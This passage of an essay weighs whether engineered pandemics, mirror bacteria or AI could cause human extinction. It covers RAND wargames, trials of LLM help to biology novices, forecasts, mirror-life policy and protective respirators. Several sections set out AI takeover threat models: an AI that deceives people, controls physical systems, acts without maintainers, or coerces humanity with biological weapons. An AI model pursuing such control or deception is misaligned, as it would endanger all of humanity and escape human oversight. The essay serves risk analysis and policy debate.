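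The researchers found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They considered deliberately heating the planet with very powerful greenhouse gases a true extinction threat, although they were unsure what AI would contribute to it. They placed pathogens between the two, judging that a combination of them could probably come close to 100% lethality and spread quickly around the world. The "key limitation", in Vermeer's words, was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect or kill them in some other way.

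Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The report is more cautious in the passages that appear in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility". The team also warned that even a viable group of survivors might die out, because a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

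The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. The last requirement makes isolated communities especially difficult for the attacker, because reaching them would take further action after most people had died, when the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly have shut down. Human attackers would have much the same problem, and would also have to survive their own pandemic.

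All this supports the isolation argument's third premise, that even a very deadly pathogen could miss some people. It is weaker support for a low probability of extinction. A scenario can fall well short of "conclusively" causing extinction and still be worryingly likely to cause it, and the team deliberately did not estimate that probability.

### An AI with no deadline

Critics of the study argue that an AI would not have to kill everyone directly. Conquerors seldom kill entire populations. For example, the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. If an AI gained lasting control over humanity with similarly limited force, it could later cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

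In past pandemics, closed borders only had to delay the disease's arrival. Delay would protect isolated people much less against an opponent that could keep looking for survivors for centuries.

One answer is that the critics have changed the question. RAND asked which methods could kill everyone, and control over people does not make a given weapon better at that. The critics respond that control does help, since a ruler can force some people to act against others. That seems true, but then the pandemic itself contributes little to the extinction. If an AI already has permanent control, humanity may have lost most of its potential whether or not disease later kills anyone. The probability of this outcome depends mainly on the chance of an AI takeover, so counting all of it as risk from engineered pandemics would be misleading. A takeover in which biological weapons play some part is harder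 to classify.

The Dutch example shows how few deaths it can take to gain control, but the rebuttal depends on control that lasts. The occupation ended after five years because outside armies defeated the occupiers.

The critics also argue, more broadly, that a system much smarter than its designers need not restrict itself to three methods that RAND's researchers thought of. A sceptic can reply that the system's tools would still be limited, and ask for a concrete example of one that would work. The critics concede that the dispute ultimately depends on whether one finds a scenario plausible, and that calculations can do little to settle it.

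### What is known about AI assistance

AI could also help people who want to cause a pandemic, long before it had goals of its own. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the most serious warnings about this as resting on "limited evidence and theoretical problems". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) now provides some direct evidence about beginners. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of biology tasks. They randomly assigned about half to use the internet alone. The others could also use large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, from three leading companies, without the usual safety filters.

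Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance easily explains the difference (P = 0.759). But the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

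So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed an important effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into one project, so even success would not have shown that they could do such work alone. However, models have improved since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial has little bearing on the attacker in the multi-pathogen reply, who would need to be far more capable than a novice.

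Most forecasters had expected AI to help more than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's results. Their median forecasts were a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. The superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. This slightly favours the superforecasters in the earlier disagreement over extinction, though the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

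The same survey asked forecasters for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After they learned the trial's results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

In an earlier survey with more alarming results, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the median of 46 experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect that before 2030, but when the researchers tested OpenAI's o3 model, they found that AI had already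 reached that level by April 2025. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models, together with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

Parry and colleagues ran their survey after AI had passed the test, and their respondents still gave a median of 0.3% before hearing about the trial, so the 1.5% figure should not be read as experts' current estimate of the risk. The two panels differed, and some of the later respondents may not have known about the test result. Still, conditional forecasts can change once the condition is met. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reached a similar range using a different method, estimating with high uncertainty that AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%.

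AI developers instead assess what their models could help someone make. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic placed its model Claude Mythos 5 between the two, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

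These are Anthropic's judgments of its own products, and they depend partly on tests that are slow to repeat. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, noted how heavily Anthropic relied on evaluations that take a lot of human work. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched that model cautiously, with almost all biology questions blocked, because harmful requests can look like ordinary research.

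None of this evidence measures the risk of extinction. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills one person in 80,000, and the 2022 tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was 8,000 times as many deaths. If AI made engineered catastrophes five times as likely and changed nothing else, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.01% to 0.05%, still far below Ord's 3.3%. The increase may be smaller if AI mainly helps novices, whose attacks would rarely be among the worst. It could be larger if AI helps experts develop something new, so Anthropic's higher threshold is more relevant to the isolation argument than the trial is.

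Thorstad could accept a substantial rise in the risk of deadly attacks without giving up his position. A commenter on the forum post *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* noted that Thorstad's posts on biological risk are mostly about extinction-level events. The commenter wrote that AI might make bioterrorism easier and a bad pandemic more likely, even if the risk of extinction "remains tiny".

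## The replies that do not require a pandemic to reach everyone

The isolation argument assumes that people catch a disease from other people. Mirror life, which Andrew Snyder-Beattie raised with Thorstad in October 2025, works differently. Ajeya (2025), in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, had put the existential risk from biology at roughly 1–3% and urged some effective altruists to move from AI safety to biosecurity. Thorstad replied that there was little evidence for such a risk, and that the threats people described to him were "not very plausible". Snyder-Beattie, commenting as ASB, answered that he would consider mirror life an existential risk "if we were unprepared". Unlike most such worries, this one was public, so outsiders could examine it. Snyder-Beattie co-wrote the 2017 risk models and now leads the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

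### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural life builds its proteins from left-handed units and its DNA from right-handed ones. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical bacteria made entirely of the opposite forms. They can't evolve from existing life, and nobody has made one.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024), 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria, warned against doing so. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to recognize mirror bacteria. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. Mirror bacteria that went unrecognized might multiply until they killed their host. They would not need to be adapted to humans in particular, so they might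 infect many kinds of animals and plants. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might leave them alone. They could then persist in the environment and repeatedly expose people to infection, including people who never met anyone who was ill.

The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Mirror cells would almost certainly resist viruses, because a normal virus cannot use a mirror cell to copy itself. Biologists infer that the immune system would fail, based on what they know about immunity and on experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Nobody can test this directly without making the organism. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and say only that they cannot rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including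 humans. They give no probability and do not predict human extinction.

Even so, this is a better reply to Thorstad than adding more ordinary pathogens. Closing a border keeps out infected travellers but not contaminated dust or wild birds. The people who looked safest in earlier sections, such as uncontacted peoples and remote islanders, could be among the worst protected, since they would have neither air filters nor antibiotics. Distance might still delay exposure, and some places might stay much less contaminated than others. But the groups' fates would no longer be independent, and Rodriguez's calculations made extinction so unlikely because they assumed independence.

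Medicine would help only some people. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), few existing antibiotics would work, there would be no vaccine at first, and treating every affected species would probably be impossible. The harm could extend to farming and the food supply. Adamala and colleagues also think that countermeasures could not stop the spread, but that they might give "limited or localized protection". That would not help most people, but it could be enough to prevent extinction.

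### Manheim's partial scepticism

David Manheim, who has co-written research on laboratory accidents, used to think the risk from mirror biology was effectively zero. After studying the technical report behind the warning, he estimated a chance of about 10% that mirror bacteria would cause a global catastrophe by default if well-intentioned researchers developed them. He agrees with the scientists' recommendations but expects the danger to turn out smaller than they fear.

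One reason is that several seemingly unrelated uncertainties would all have to turn out badly. For example, mirror bacteria might grow slowly, and it is unclear whether a weakened immune response would still be fast enough to control them. Manheim also hopes that mirror versions of existing antibiotics will be safe for people, which researchers could test without making any mirror bacteria.

His other reason is that most newly identified risks look less serious over time. If 10% is well calibrated, about nine in ten such estimates should fall as evidence comes in, and the tenth should rise to nearly 100%. The average is still 10%, so this pattern is not a reason to go below 10% today. The past false alarms that Manheim mentions, such as runaway nanotechnology, are a reason to start from a low estimate, and his 10% already takes them into account.

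Manheim's most worrying point is that, if he is wrong, an organism that defeats human immunity would probably defeat that of other mammals too, so containing it would mean controlling pets, livestock and wildlife for a long time. He therefore thinks it would be almost as likely to kill tens of millions of people as tens of thousands. But tens of millions is under 1% of humanity, and he doesn't extend the reasoning to everyone.

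Even if someone were certain to create mirror bacteria this century and Manheim's 10% were right, mirror bacteria alone would account for Ord's 3.3% only if one in three of the resulting catastrophes were existential. Nobody has published an argument for a figure like that, and it is far from certain that anyone will create mirror bacteria this century.

### Restraint in 2026

Most estimates suggest that mirror life is many years away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein 2026) gives 10 to 30 years, but George Church, a geneticist who signed the 2024 warning, has suggested that it could happen within a couple of years.

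Many of the scientists best placed to create mirror bacteria have turned against doing so. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that leading researchers in China, the United States and Europe agree that nobody should create them, and that a German biosafety committee's independent review supported the main findings of the warning. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, nobody is believed to be trying to create them at present. A brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, as summarized by the United Nations University, warns that mirror life could threaten humanity with catastrophe in some scenarios. BBC Science Focus dates the board's conclusions to March 2026 and reports that the board thinks the ability to develop mirror life is growing.

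Formal rules are further behind, and no government has yet passed a law against creating mirror life. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that prohibits federal funding for several kinds of high-risk biology. The Chinese outlet 虎嗅网, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that these include mirror-life research, and that institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The policy does not cover privately funded work, and extending it to such work would take new legislation. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, while Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told The Biologist he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed the warning.

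Scientists disagree about whether strict rules are needed yet. At a 2026 workshop of the US National Academies, speakers noted significant uncertainty and disagreement among experts about the risk. One suggested that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism, and another thought it premature to settle on ways of reducing the risk.

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that lasting prevention depends on cooperation between scientific powers, especially the United States and China, and that secrecy would be impractical and destabilizing. That seems right, since a single country or laboratory could undo everyone else's restraint. But mirror bacteria have few foreseeable benefits that scientists couldn't get in other ways, so the world would lose much less by giving them up than by giving up most dangerous technologies.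 Snyder-Beattie thinks recent efforts have made it much less likely that well-meaning scientists will create mirror bacteria.

### Respirators and filtered air

If mirror bacteria did spread, survival would depend on keeping them out of people's bodies. Snyder-Beattie once assumed that this would take something like spacesuits and airlocks. He found it plausible that, as Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, had proposed in 2020, advanced AI would first make the world rich enough to build whole cities as secure as the highest-containment laboratories. After more calculations, Snyder-Beattie now thinks that existing respirators and good air filters could protect a person or a household from the bacteria.

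He concentrates on the air because it is the hardest route to block, while water, food and surfaces are easier to sterilize. His essay *The Four Pillars* compares several kinds of protection. Disposable N95 masks have a protection factor of about 10 to 100, which means the wearer inhales between a tenth and a hundredth of the particles in the air. Reusable rubber respirators cost $20 to $80 and reach factors of 100 to over 1,000. Powered respirators, which use a fan to supply filtered air, cost $600 to $2,500 and reach about 10,000.

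Whether a 10,000-fold reduction is enough depends on how many mirror bacteria the air contains and how many it takes to infect someone. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10,000*, a separate analysis of filtered shelters, uses 10 million bacteria per cubic metre as a generous upper limit, based on the highest counts during dust storms. At that concentration, a person who breathes 10 cubic metres of air a day would inhale 100 million bacteria without a respirator, or 10,000 with the best of these respirators. That would still be far too many if a single mirror bacterium could kill.

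But real exposure would probably be far lower. The limit is the total for all bacteria at the height of a storm, while mirror bacteria would have to compete with natural ones for food and might be rare in most outdoor air. The nose and airways also trap or clear many particles without help from the immune system, so infection might take far more than one bacterium. Exposure and the number of bacteria needed for infection are both very uncertain, and according to the shelter analysis, dying vegetation could make dust storms more common.

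Food is a separate problem, since respirators don't protect crops. Snyder-Beattie cites a report by a colleague, Adin Richards, on surviving attacks on agriculture. He concludes that even if every crop vanished at once, people could make enough food from natural gas to keep hundreds of millions alive. This is less reassuring if the same organism is also killing people, because production needs workers, power and transport. Protective equipment must therefore reach essential workers, and most of it must be made before the disaster. Snyder-Beattie thinks today's philanthropic budgets might be enough to protect tens of millions of people.

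That is hundreds of times more than 80,000 survivors, the number above which Rodriguez thinks extinction is less likely than not. James Smith, who signed the 2024 warning and directs a fund for discussions of the risk, is less optimistic. He thinks the best realistic outcome is protecting fairly small populations and enough food for the species to survive. That would avoid extinction, but the pandemic would still be among the worst events in history.

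### Catastrophe with survivors

A pandemic might also leave millions of survivors who never rebuild an industrial civilization, or who die out in a later disaster. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe, and both could happen even if people on remote islands survived the pandemic.

The usual answer is that survivors would keep much of what humanity has learned. A pandemic kills people but leaves behind books, machines, roads and seeds. Thorstad can point to Europe's recovery from its plagues, but those plagues didn't kill 99% of people, and medieval farmers depended much less on distant specialists than modern farmers do. Much industrial knowledge also consists of skills that workers learn from each other rather than from books. Earlier generations would have used up the most accessible coal and oil, although survivors could reuse a great deal of refined metal.

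The recovery doesn't have to be quick, however. What matters for the long-term future is whether it ever happens. Suppose that in each century the survivors have a constant chance r of rebuilding and a constant chance e of dying out first. The probability that they eventually rebuild is then

P(recovery) = r / (r + e)

If r is 10% and e is 1%, the probability is 91%. If both are 1%, it falls to 50%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that slow progress is dangerous mainly when the survivors are also fragile. The RAND team's warning about the next catastrophe is a reason to assume a higher e.

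Snyder-Beattie's own argument about natural risks is a reason to lower the estimated chance that survivors of a collapse would die out. He infers from humanity's hundreds of thousands of years of existence that the chance of extinction from a natural disease is below one in a million. For most of that time humans were few and had no industry, much like the survivors of a collapse. Unlike those survivors, they already knew how to live that way and didn't face leftover weapons or a persistent engineered organism. Still, given this record, it is hard to see why a few million people would die out from natural causes before they had many chances to rebuild. A permanent obstacle to recovery, which would make r zero, is the stronger version of the worry, but its defenders need to say what the obstacle would be.

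The other indirect route is an AI takeover. RAND's critics argued that a takeover need not begin by killing everyone. Snyder-Beattie includes cases where AI systems merely threaten to use biological weapons, or where several of them compete and bargain. Isolation does not protect against losing control in this way.

### How much Snyder-Beattie concedes

In two posts written after *The Four Pillars*, Snyder-Beattie says he has come to believe that biological threats, "even in exotic cases", are unlikely to cause human extinction directly, and that most existential biological risk probably comes through the indirect routes. He adds that it is hard to be confident about this. He also thinks direct extinction might require a great deal of infection from the environment, since people could otherwise survive by keeping away from each other. For diseases that spread from person to person, this is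 essentially Thorstad's argument.

He assigns more than 95% of the risk to threats that infect people, less than 5% to attacks on agriculture and less than 1% to attacks on the planet's habitability. He is confident about the last figure because physical limits constrain such attacks. For example, the oxygen in the atmosphere would last over 1,000 years even if all photosynthesis stopped.

Leaving aside AI systems acting on their own, he attributes about 80% of the risk of a catastrophe that kills a substantial fraction of humanity to terrorists and other non-state groups, 15% to states and 5% to accidents in civilian research. He says this division by source relies on "vibes and heuristics". He agrees with Thorstad that past bioterrorism has been rare and feeble but, unlike Thorstad, attributes this mainly to technological limits that AI could remove.

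None of this makes the total risk small. In an interview recorded in August 2025, Snyder-Beattie put the chance of human extinction from a biological catastrophe within our lifetimes at 1–3%. The later posts don't revise that number, and an outcome with a 1% chance is still unlikely. If most of the risk is of permanent collapse or AI takeover, isolation removes only the smaller part, and longtermists would have nearly the same reason to prevent the rest.

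It is also unclear what the commonly quoted figures include. Ajeya, who largely defers to Snyder-Beattie on biological risk, guesses that the 1–3% covers people who use AI to make worse pathogens but leaves out AI systems that use pathogens to take over. If so, the estimate excludes one of the main indirect routes in the posts, and the 1–3% has to come from direct extinction, failed recovery and any remaining routes. Snyder-Beattie has not published a calculation that divides the figure among them. He wrote the posts to share his worldview rather than to persuade sceptics, and he won't describe some of his examples publicly. His partial agreement with Thorstad therefore makes the case for direct extinction look weaker, but he has not given the detailed argument for a high total that Thorstad has been asking for.
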